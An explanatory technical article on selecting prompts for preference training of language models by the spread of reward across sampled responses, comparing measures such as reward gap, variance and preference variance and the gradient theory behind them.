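# Selecting language-model prompts by the spread of reward across sampled responses

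## What does it mean to choose prompts by the spread of reward?

Most chatbots go through a stage of training on preferences. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores or compares them, and adjusts the model so that responses like the better ones become more likely. Scoring and training cost money, and prompts are plentiful, so some developers first choose which prompts to use. One way is to choose by the spread of reward, which means keeping a prompt if its sampled responses get widely different scores and dropping it if they all score about the same.

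*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two prompts. When asked "Are you an AI assistant?", a chatbot answers yes in slightly different words each time, so a label recording which of two answers a person prefers gives almost no information about how the model should behave. When asked "How to hack a computer?", the chatbot may refuse or give usable instructions, and a label can separate the refusal from the working attack. A trainer who could afford only one label would therefore choose the hacking question.

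The intuition leaves open who scores the responses and at what step the prompt is dropped. Both details matter, and they are easier to see with the training procedure laid out.

### The training procedure

The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *reward model* is a second network that gives a response a number $r(x,y)$, a proxy for how much a person would like it. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse).

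The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its level. So a prompt whose responses all score 9 is equivalent here to one whose responses all score 2, because every comparison has a probability of 0.5.

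Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training loss on this formula. The method, DPO for short, gives every preference pair a loss and minimizes the average over all pairs:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log h(y_w) - \beta \log h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen, usually the model before preference training. The ratio $h(y)$ is the policy's probability of a response $y$ divided by the reference's. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference.

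Each term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward, positive when the policy is more likely than the reference to produce the response. The policy $\pi$ that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference is $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. This leaves the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit rewards in place of $r$.

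RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the older method, fits a separate reward model to the labelled pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score under that model, with a penalty for drifting from the reference. DPO aims at the same optimum but trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The DPO loss does not include the reward model's score. Once a pair is labeled, a score gap of 0.1 has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 5. Spread can therefore affect DPO only through which texts are paired and how often the labels are correct.

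In its original form DPO trains once, on a fixed dataset that other models may have written. Iterative DPO repeats the process with fresh responses from the current policy. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023) uses that name for it, and there a second round raised DPO's win rate from 50.2% to 53.6%. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) documents a full recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One round goes like this:

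1. Draw prompts: 20,000 of them, from a set of 60,000 that lasts for three rounds.
2. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random).
3. Score every response with a reward model.
4. Form a pair from the highest-scored and the lowest-scored response, and drop the prompt if the two are identical.
5. Label the pair. In this recipe the reward model's ranking is the label; elsewhere a person or a stronger language model decides which response is better.
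6. Train with DPO on all the pairs gathered so far, and go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

A round produces 320,000 responses and trains on at most 40,000 of them.

Step 4, best-versus-worst pairing, is close to a default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in the standard algorithm for online DPO, a variant that generates new pairs at every training step. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe it as conventional practice, typically with five responses per prompt. It isn't always the best choice, though. When they sampled more responses, up to 200 per prompt, the trained models mostly failed to improve and some got worse.

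### Where selection can enter

Before labelling, a developer can measure the spread with a cheap scorer and send only the promising prompts to an expensive annotator. This saves labels but not sampling or scoring, because measuring a prompt's spread requires sampling and scoring its responses. It also requires the scorer and the annotator to be different. Where the reward model also does the labelling, as in *RLHF Workflow*, the scores are already the labels, so dropping prompts at that stage can save only training.

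Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested selecting response pairs before labelling them. They sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, ranked the pairs by the margin between the policy's own implicit rewards, and sent only the selected pairs to an annotator (a reward model standing in for a human expert). Models trained on the pairs with the smallest margins performed better than models trained on random pairs, and models trained on the pairs with the largest margins performed worse.

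This need not contradict the hacking example, because whether a spread counts as wide depends on whose scores are used. A small implicit margin means that the policy's own ranking of the two responses is close to a guess, but one may still be clearly better. The annotator agreed with the policy's ranking on 55% of the pairs with the smallest margin for their prompt and 63% of those with the largest.

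A developer can also select prompts after scoring, by discarding those whose responses have scores too close together. This doesn't reduce labeling, which is already done, but it saves training compute. It also makes the data cleaner, because by the Bradley–Terry formula a label on two nearly equal responses is nearly random, and DPO treats it like any other label.

Choosing prompts is separate from choosing which pair of responses to train on for each prompt. Four responses form six possible pairs and sixteen form 120, and best-versus-worst pairing takes the pair with the widest reward gap. The two choices are easy to confuse because, under this pairing, a prompt's reward gap (its highest score minus its lowest) is exactly the gap inside its training pair. Anyone who selects prompts by reward gap is then also selecting pairs by reward gap, and cannot tell from a good result which selection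 produced it.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a production pipeline that combines these choices. The team trained a family of openly documented Japanese models with supervised fine-tuning and then a single round of DPO. They drew prompts mainly at random from the fine-tuning data and added one set of safety prompts. They sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and paired the best with the worst. Helpfulness scores ran from 1 to 10 and safety scores from 1 to 5.

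The team then kept a helpfulness prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than its worst. For a safety prompt, the best response had to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst. The team also discarded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

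A pipeline that draws prompts at random still selects them by reward gap, but only after generating and judging four responses to each. A zero-spread prompt, one whose responses all get the same score, can never pass either threshold. One source of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs for the smaller model at low reasoning effort and 874 at high effort. Longer reasoning may produce more correct answers, so that the four responses tie more often. Limits on response length may also explain part of the drop.

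### Spread under one scorer, disagreement between scorers

The spread discussed so far is across several responses rated by a single scorer. Disagreement among several reward models rating the same responses is a different quantity, although it is also described with terms like "variance" and "uncertainty".

Two reward models can show the same spread on a prompt whether or not they agree about which response is better. Suppose both models give one response 8 and another 3. Each shows a gap of 5, which is decent evidence that the responses differ in quality. If the second model instead gives them 3 and 8, its gap is still 5, but the models now rank the responses in opposite orders. That gap is evidence that somebody should check the reward models, and a human label might be especially useful because the models disagree. A developer who drops low-spread prompts may therefore end up with quite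 a different training set from one who seeks out disagreement between reward models.

### The datasets and the benchmarks

A few datasets supply most of the prompts. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Guo and colleagues mistakenly call these labels human annotations. Findings about the original UltraFeedback labels therefore describe GPT-4's preferences.

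The human-labeled dataset HH-RLHF comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In the data described by *Constitutional AI* (2022), a crowdworker compares two model responses to each prompt and marks the more helpful or the more harmless one. Two responses are too few to estimate the spread of reward reliably, so selecting HH-RLHF prompts by spread requires sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model.

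WildChat has prompts but no preference labels. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to record the conversations, and gathered about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. Data added since then need care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a version running to July 2025, reports huge spikes in daily traffic and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that is not really conversation.

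Most experimenters test the trained models on two benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

Raw win rates strongly favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for length, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this length-controlled win rate, the same two instructions gave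 scores of 41.9% and 51.6%.

Arena-Hard, the tougher set, comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, in which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 user queries from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena down to 500 demanding ones, many of them technical. A judge model compares each answer with one from a strong baseline such as GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order of the two answers swapped.

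In *RLHF Workflow*, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.2% before preference training to 22.5% with ordinary DPO and 31.3% with iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding figures were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1. Differences between ways of choosing prompts can be much smaller than these gains. The standard error of a raw win rate can reach 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 questions and 2.2 on Arena-Hard's 500, so a lead of a point or two from a single training run may well be due to chance.

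## How is the spread measured, and do the measures agree?

To rank prompts by spread, a developer has to turn each prompt's handful of scores into one number. At least five formulas do this. All of them give zero when every response gets the same score, but they can disagree widely on other prompts.

### Five formulas

Suppose the policy gives $n$ responses to a prompt, and one reward model gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, with mean $\bar r$.

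*Reward variance* is the average squared distance of a score from the mean. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it over every response the policy could give, each weighted by its probability. The usual estimate from a sample is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}(r_i - r_j)^2$$

The right-hand form is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses. So variance depends only on these differences, even though its usual formula contains the mean.

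The *reward gap* is the highest score minus the lowest. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses it, along with *best minus average* and *best minus second best*, to estimate a prompt's *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible response. The best possible response is unknown, so all three measures use the best sampled response in its place. The system then rewrites the prompts with the highest estimated regret into new training prompts. It uses the reward gap when the responses come from an earlier checkpoint and best minus average when training is online, because those choices worked well in the paper's experiments.

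*Preference variance*, or PVar, comes from Guo and colleagues. It first converts each difference in score into a Bradley–Terry probability, $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and then measures how far those probabilities lie from a coin flip:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The mean probability is always ½ because every pair enters the sum in both orders and $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. Five responses give 20 terms but only 10 distinct values.

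In the formal definition, the probabilities come from the policy's own implicit rewards. This definition can't be used to choose prompts before training, because when DPO starts from its reference model, every implicit reward is zero, so every prompt has a PVar of zero. Guo and colleagues instead use a fixed outside reward model, though the only reason they give is that the implicit rewards keep changing as the policy trains.

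### How PVar relates to variance

For small differences, PVar is just variance in other units. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope ¼, so $\sigma(d) \approx \tfrac12 + d/4$, and a pair whose scores differ by $d$ contributes about $d^2/16$. The average of $d^2$ over all pairs is $2s^2$, by the identity above. Therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}} \approx \frac{2s^2}{16} = \frac{s^2}{8}$$

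PVar is approximately an eighth of the variance of the scores. For example, the scores (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) have a variance of 0.0167, so the approximation gives 0.00208, while the exact PVar is 0.00206. If all the scores lie between 0 and 1, the approximation is never off by more than about 15%.

The logistic curve flattens out for large differences. A pair whose rewards differ by 3 contributes 0.205, and a pair whose rewards differ by 6 contributes 0.248. Every pair contributes less than 0.25, so PVar stays below 0.25. PVar also never exceeds $s^2/8$, because the logistic curve's slope is at most ¼. Low variance therefore guarantees low PVar, but high variance does not guarantee high PVar.

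The ceiling is lower for a prompt with only two kinds of outcome. Say a share $q$ of the responses get one score and the rest get a score lower by $\Delta$. Two random responses differ in kind with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most ½, so

$$\mathrm{PVar} = 2q(1-q)\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\right)^2 < \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.125$$

An estimate from a few samples can exceed this limit because it never pairs a response with itself. When four responses split evenly, four of the six pairs are mixed, so the maximum is 0.167. With sixteen responses, the maximum falls to 0.133.

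Guo and colleagues give the hacking prompt as an example of high PVar. But if all refusals score about the same and all working attacks score about the same, the prompt's PVar can reach only half the maximum of 0.25, however much better the refusals score. A PVar close to 0.25 requires all the responses' scores to be far apart from each other. For example, five responses scoring 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 would have a PVar of 0.23.

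Guo and colleagues report values from near 0 to 0.25, with five responses per prompt. Their reward model's scores must therefore span ten points or more for some prompts. Over that range, the flattening has a large effect, and an eighth of the variance is a very poor approximation.

### A worked example

Take four prompts with four responses each. Prompt A scores (2, 2, 2, 2), so it is a zero-spread prompt and gets zero on everything. The other three are more interesting:

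- B = (0, 1, 2, 3), an even range of quality
- C = (2, 2, 2, −4), three equally good responses and one disaster
- D = (0, 0, 4, 4), two good responses and two poor ones

The mean of C is 0.5. The three good responses each lie 1.5 above it, and the bad one lies 4.5 below. The squared distances add up to 3 × 2.25 + 20.25 = 27, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 9.

PVar averages the contributions of the six pairs of responses. In C, the three pairs of good responses contribute nothing, and the three pairs that include the disastrous response differ by 6 and contribute 0.2475 each, so the average is 0.743 / 6 = 0.124. In D, four pairs differ by 4 and contribute 0.232 each, so the average over all six is 0.155. In B, all six pairs contribute, but three of them differ by only 1 and contribute just 0.053 each, so the average is 0.109.

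| Measure | B | C | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 3 | 6 | 4 | C |
| Reward variance | 1.67 | 9 | 5.33 | C |
| Best minus average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | D |
| PVar | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.155 | D |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

Every prompt except A ranks first on at least one measure of spread, so a developer who can keep only one of the four could justify choosing any of the other three as the prompt with the widest spread.

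The gap and the variance both rank C first because of a single disastrous response. The gap uses only the highest and lowest scores. Variance uses all the scores, but squaring gives the most weight to the one furthest from the mean, so the disastrous response accounts for 20.25 of C's total squared deviation of 27. Without that response, C would have zero spread.

PVar is closer to a count of the pairs in which one response clearly beats the other. A single outlier can affect only the pairs it belongs to, so its effect on PVar is limited. D has a higher PVar than C because it has more clear-cut pairs, even though its largest difference is smaller than C's.

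Best minus average is how much the policy's mean score would rise if it always gave the best of its sampled responses. Best minus second best is large only when one response scores far above all the others. It is zero when two responses tie for first, however low the rest score. Such ties will be common when the scorer gives whole numbers, like the 1-to-10 ratings in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline.

The measures also differ in how they respond to a change of sign, which the table doesn't show. Reversing the sign of each reward in C gives (−2, −2, −2, 4), one good response among three bad ones. The gap, the variance and PVar stay the same, but best minus average rises from 1.5 to 4.5, and best minus second best from 0 to 6. On the reversed prompt, the policy usually fails but can succeed, which seems a rather different training opportunity from a prompt where it usually succeeds.

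The same problem comes up with pass/fail rewards, where the variance is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, so a success rate of 10% has the same variance as one of 90%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a method for choosing high-variance prompts in that setting. It favors keeping prompts that the policy rarely solves over nearly solved ones, because the variance of rarely solved prompts should rise as the policy improves, while that of nearly solved prompts is already falling.

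### Is PVar better than plain variance?

Guo and colleagues say they prefer PVar to reward variance because the DPO loss depends on differences in reward, not on absolute levels. They write that a prompt could have responses with high but very similar rewards, giving "low PVar, but potentially high reward variance".

This is a mistake. Variance, like DPO, depends on the differences between rewards, so responses with similar rewards have low variance whether the rewards are high or low. For example, the scores (9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3) and (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) both have a variance of 0.0167.

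A better argument for PVar is that it resists outliers. If nine of ten responses score 2 and the other scores −18, the variance is 40, which is 24 times that of prompt B, but PVar is 0.05, less than half that of B. So some prompts do have high variance and low PVar, and they are the ones where nearly all the responses have similar scores and one score is far from the rest.

Whether such a prompt should rank low depends on the outlier. If the reward model has misjudged an ordinary response, PVar's cap usefully limits the effect of that error. If the tenth response contains working instructions for an attack, a safety team may want to keep the prompt. Guo and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this because they test PVar against the reward gap, not reward variance.

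### The number of samples

The measured spread also depends on factors unrelated to the prompt, most obviously the number of responses the developer samples. With more samples, one is more likely to be unusually good or bad, so the gap between the highest and lowest rewards tends to grow.

The expected gap between the highest and lowest reward grows with the number of samples. For normally distributed measurements, the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, a table for industrial quality control, gives a gap of 1.13 standard deviations for two samples, 2.33 for five, 2.85 for eight and 3.53 for sixteen. For the 200 samples that Xiao and colleagues drew per prompt, it would be about 5.5. They treat the rewards for one prompt as roughly normal but note that real scores are often skewed or clustered, so these figures are only a guide.

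A fixed threshold is therefore easier to pass when more responses are sampled. The LLM-jp-4 team used a 2-point threshold for helpfulness prompts, with four responses per prompt. A prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 has an expected gap of 2.06 with four responses, so it is a borderline case. With eight responses, it would usually pass.

Best minus average grows in the same way, at half the rate. Best minus second best shrinks, from 1.13 standard deviations with two samples to 0.67 with five and 0.57 with eight, because more samples score near the top. Variance and PVar are both averages over pairs, so their expected values don't depend on the number of samples.

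Both measures are still noisy with five samples. According to the York table, the gap between the highest and lowest of five normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.86, or 37% of its expected value. The figure for the sample standard deviation is 36%, so a developer with five samples loses little by using the gap instead if the scores are close to normal. But if one prompt's true spread is one and a half times another's, noise of this size will put the two in the wrong order slightly more than one time in five. With only two samples per prompt, the noise rises to 76%.

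Spread is even harder to measure when one outcome is rare. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the estimated variance is zero whenever all the sampled rewards are identical. If a chatbot gives a working attack one time in ten when someone asks how to hack a computer, four samples will all have the same outcome 66% of the time, and the prompt will appear to have zero spread. With sixteen samples, this still happens 19% of the time.

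### The policy, the temperature and noise in the scores

A prompt's reward spread depends partly on the policy that generates the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give high variance for one policy and low variance for another, because variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to generate. A ranking of prompts made with one policy may therefore not hold for another, and in iterative DPO the policy changes every round.

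Temperature changes the policy's behavior without any training. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sampler rescales the scores behind the next-token probabilities, so a temperature $T$ below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely and the responses less diverse. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

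Lowering the temperature can make rare responses much rarer. Suppose the chatbot's first word decides whether it refuses or complies, and it complies with probability 10% at temperature 1. At 0.7, the temperature Guo and colleagues used, the probability falls to about 4%, and the chance of seeing at least one compliant response among five falls from 41% to 19%. A developer who wants to find prompts that occasionally get a compliant response should probably sample at a higher temperature than one who wants to know how the deployed chatbot behaves.

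*IRPM* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the sampling temperature when training generative reward models, which write out their judgments as text: too low a temperature makes the samples in a group too similar, and too high a temperature makes the scores noisier.

The reward model also adds noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each score as a true utility plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. If the errors are independent of the utilities, the measured variance is on average the true variance plus $\tau^2$. Five equally good responses would then show a gap of about $2.33\tau$ from noise alone. With only one score per response, no formula for the spread can separate the true variance from the noise.

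### The reward model's scale

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores changes none of the five measures. This is useful because Bradley–Terry training leaves such a constant unconstrained, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. A reward model can therefore score every response to cooking prompts 3 points too high and still have a perfect training loss. That error would distort any attempt to pick the highest-scoring responses across a whole dataset, but it doesn't affect the spread for each prompt.

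Stretching the scale does change the values. Doubling every score doubles the gap, the best minus the average, and the best minus the second best, and it quadruples the variance. Stretching every prompt's scores by the same factor leaves the order of the prompts unchanged on these measures, but it can change the order on PVar.

| Scores multiplied by | PVar of B | PVar of C | PVar of D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
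| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.006 | C, D, B |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.155 | D, C, B |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.167 | B, D, C |

With rewards at a tenth of their original scale, PVar ranks the prompts in the same order as variance. At ten times the original scale, it reverses that order, because any difference in reward between two responses counts as a certain win, and B is the only prompt with no ties. Two reward models whose rewards differ only by a constant factor could therefore lead to opposite choices of prompt.

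In a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry reward model, the size of a response's lead should correspond to how often people prefer it, so PVar measures the variance in preference. A language model's ratings from 1 to 10 need not correspond to preferences in this way. If they are put into the formula unchanged, a lead of 3 points counts as 95% certainty that the response is preferred, however often people would actually prefer it.

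Razin and colleagues normalize the scores when they compare reward models, so that a higher variance reflects better separation rather than a larger scale. The problem is harder when a single reward model uses a wider scale for some prompts than for others. If it used a wider scale for code than for poetry, all five measures would favor code. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) warns that a scheduler in reinforcement learning may prioritize prompts purely because their rewards are on a larger scale, and recommends first mapping the scales onto a shared range.

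Rescaling rewards by dataset or type of task can remove an unfair advantage. But if a developer rescales each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation, every prompt with nonzero spread ends up with a variance of exactly 1, so the spread no longer distinguishes those prompts from one another.

Some training methods divide rewards by their spread during the training step. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, takes each response's reward, subtracts the mean reward across responses to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* shows that this division magnifies tiny differences in reward between responses, which does harm when those differences are mostly noise.

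*SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026), which selects prompts for training image generators with a method of this family, argues that a statistic of the rewards isn't directly tied to how the training objective uses a prompt. It instead ranks prompts by the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly each prompt pushes on the model's parameters. It predicts this size from the prompt's text, using gradients recorded in earlier training steps.

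## Why would a prompt whose responses score alike teach the model little?

In reinforcement learning, a prompt whose responses all get the same score produces no reward gradient, and one whose responses score nearly alike usually produces a small gradient. The argument is weaker for DPO because the published proof has a gap at the step that introduces the labels, although a different argument closes part of it.

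### Equal scores cancel out

RLHF normally uses a policy-gradient method. For each response $y_i$ there is a direction $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ that makes the response more likely when the parameters move along it. A simple version with a group baseline samples $n$ responses to a prompt and moves the parameters along

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, g_i$$

The difference $r_i - \bar r$ is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses that score above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. In the worked example, prompt D scored (0, 0, 4, 4), so its advantages are −2, −2, 2 and 2. Prompt A scored (2, 2, 2, 2), so all four advantages are zero, and the sum is zero whatever the directions are.

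A prompt that the model always fails contributes as little as one it always gets right. In both cases, only the penalty for drifting from the reference policy still updates the model, and that penalty doesn't depend on the reward.

Subtracting the mean removes only sampling noise here, not signal. Without this baseline, training on prompt A would raise the probability of all four sampled responses, but over many samples these updates would average to zero because the probabilities must sum to one.

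For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update exactly. If $k$ of $n$ responses are right, GRPO moves the parameters along

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and the wrong responses. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight responses it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when only one response is right, and 0 when all eight agree.

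Bay and Yearick's conclusion that "the disagreement is exactly the size of the training update" holds in their one-parameter example, where the difference in brackets always equals 1. In a real model, the length of that difference varies from prompt to prompt, so two evenly split prompts can produce updates of quite different sizes.

### Nearly equal scores

With more and more samples, the sum above approaches the gradient of the prompt's expected reward $V$, which is the average of $(r - \bar r)\,g$ over everything the policy might say. If no direction $g$ is longer than some number $M$, then

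$$\|\nabla V\| \;\le\; M \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|r - \bar r| \;\le\; M \cdot \mathrm{STD}(r)$$

So a small standard deviation forces a small gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla V\| \;\le\; 6\,T\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the network's outputs change when its parameters change. The bound could be tighter. No direction $g$ can be longer than $\sqrt2\,T\gamma$, so the argument above gives the smaller bound $\sqrt2\,T\gamma\cdot\mathrm{STD}(r)$.

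The mean reward doesn't appear, so if every answer the model is likely to give is equally bad, the gradient is close to zero, however much room there is to improve. The 2023 paper extends the result to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and a low-spread prompt's share of it stays tiny.

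To test this in practice, the team trained GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small models by current standards, on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. Three had many prompts with a low mean reward and almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers directly.

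Poor exploration could also explain this, since the sampler may never find a good answer if good answers are rare. The team therefore built small classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They pretrained each model on several random labels per input, then rewarded only one label per input. For some inputs, the rewarded label was not among the labels the model had seen with that input. Reinforcement learning still failed to get a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

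For a simplified linear model, they also prove that training time grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most as fast as $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised training. At a standard deviation of 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants.

I would be a mistake to read these results as showing that low-spread prompts have nothing to teach.

On NarrativeQA, supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54, while higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for randomness didn't help. Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps still gave 96% of the final reward reached with full fine-tuning. The model had much to learn from those prompts but couldn't learn it from its own samples. Dropping such a prompt saves compute but leaves the model unable to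 answer it.

In 2025, Razin and colleagues used the bound on the gradient to derive a lower bound on training time. They show that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $\bar v^{-1/3}$, where $\bar v$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this average variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound ten times larger.

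Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be poor for training. The team took the reward they treated as the true reward and compressed its scores without changing any ranking. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than models trained with less accurate rewards. Across six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward.

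This evidence is about reward models, though, and only indirectly about prompts. Every run in that comparison used the same prompts, and six points are few for a correlation. The paper leaves data selection to future research.

### Near-ties under GRPO

In GRPO, a small spread in scores doesn't necessarily produce a small update, because GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With two responses, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Scores of 5.00 and 5.01 give advantages of −1 and 1, and so do scores of 1 and 9. If the two scores are exactly equal, both advantages are zero.

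This scaling is fairly harmless for pass/fail rewards. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, calculate that with eight responses it stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. It is worse for graded rewards. They train a model to recommend films, and one reward they consider is the share of people in a discussion who named the film. If 40 people replied and only one response in the group recommends a film that any of them named, that response gets the same advantage whether one person named the film or all 40 did. One run with this reward diverged, but a similar run with a control on response length trained normally, so they treat the film calculation as a worst case.

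*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". A developer who uses GRPO with a graded reward model therefore has a reason to drop near-ties, because they produce larger updates than such small score differences justify, which is almost the opposite of a vanishing gradient.

### Does a wide spread guarantee progress?

Because the bounds so far are upper bounds, they show that low spread means a small gradient, at least without GRPO's division, but not that high spread means a large or useful one.

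Razin and colleagues found a case where a large gradient didn't help. Of four public reward models they tested, RM-Gemma-2B induced the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments.

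*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) illustrates the same point with a group of eight correct responses, whose rewards have zero spread, by adding made-up wrong answers with a reward of zero. Each correct response gets a GRPO advantage of 0.33 with one wrong answer added and 3.5 with a hundred. Someone who only wanted large advantages would keep adding wrong answers forever, even though the correct responses stay the same.

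What a selector of high-spread prompts would really like is a lower bound. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, a project on models that reason about images, offer one. Their "variance–progress theorem" concerns a single gradient step on one prompt with a small enough learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain in } V] \;\ge\; \frac{\eta\, c}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

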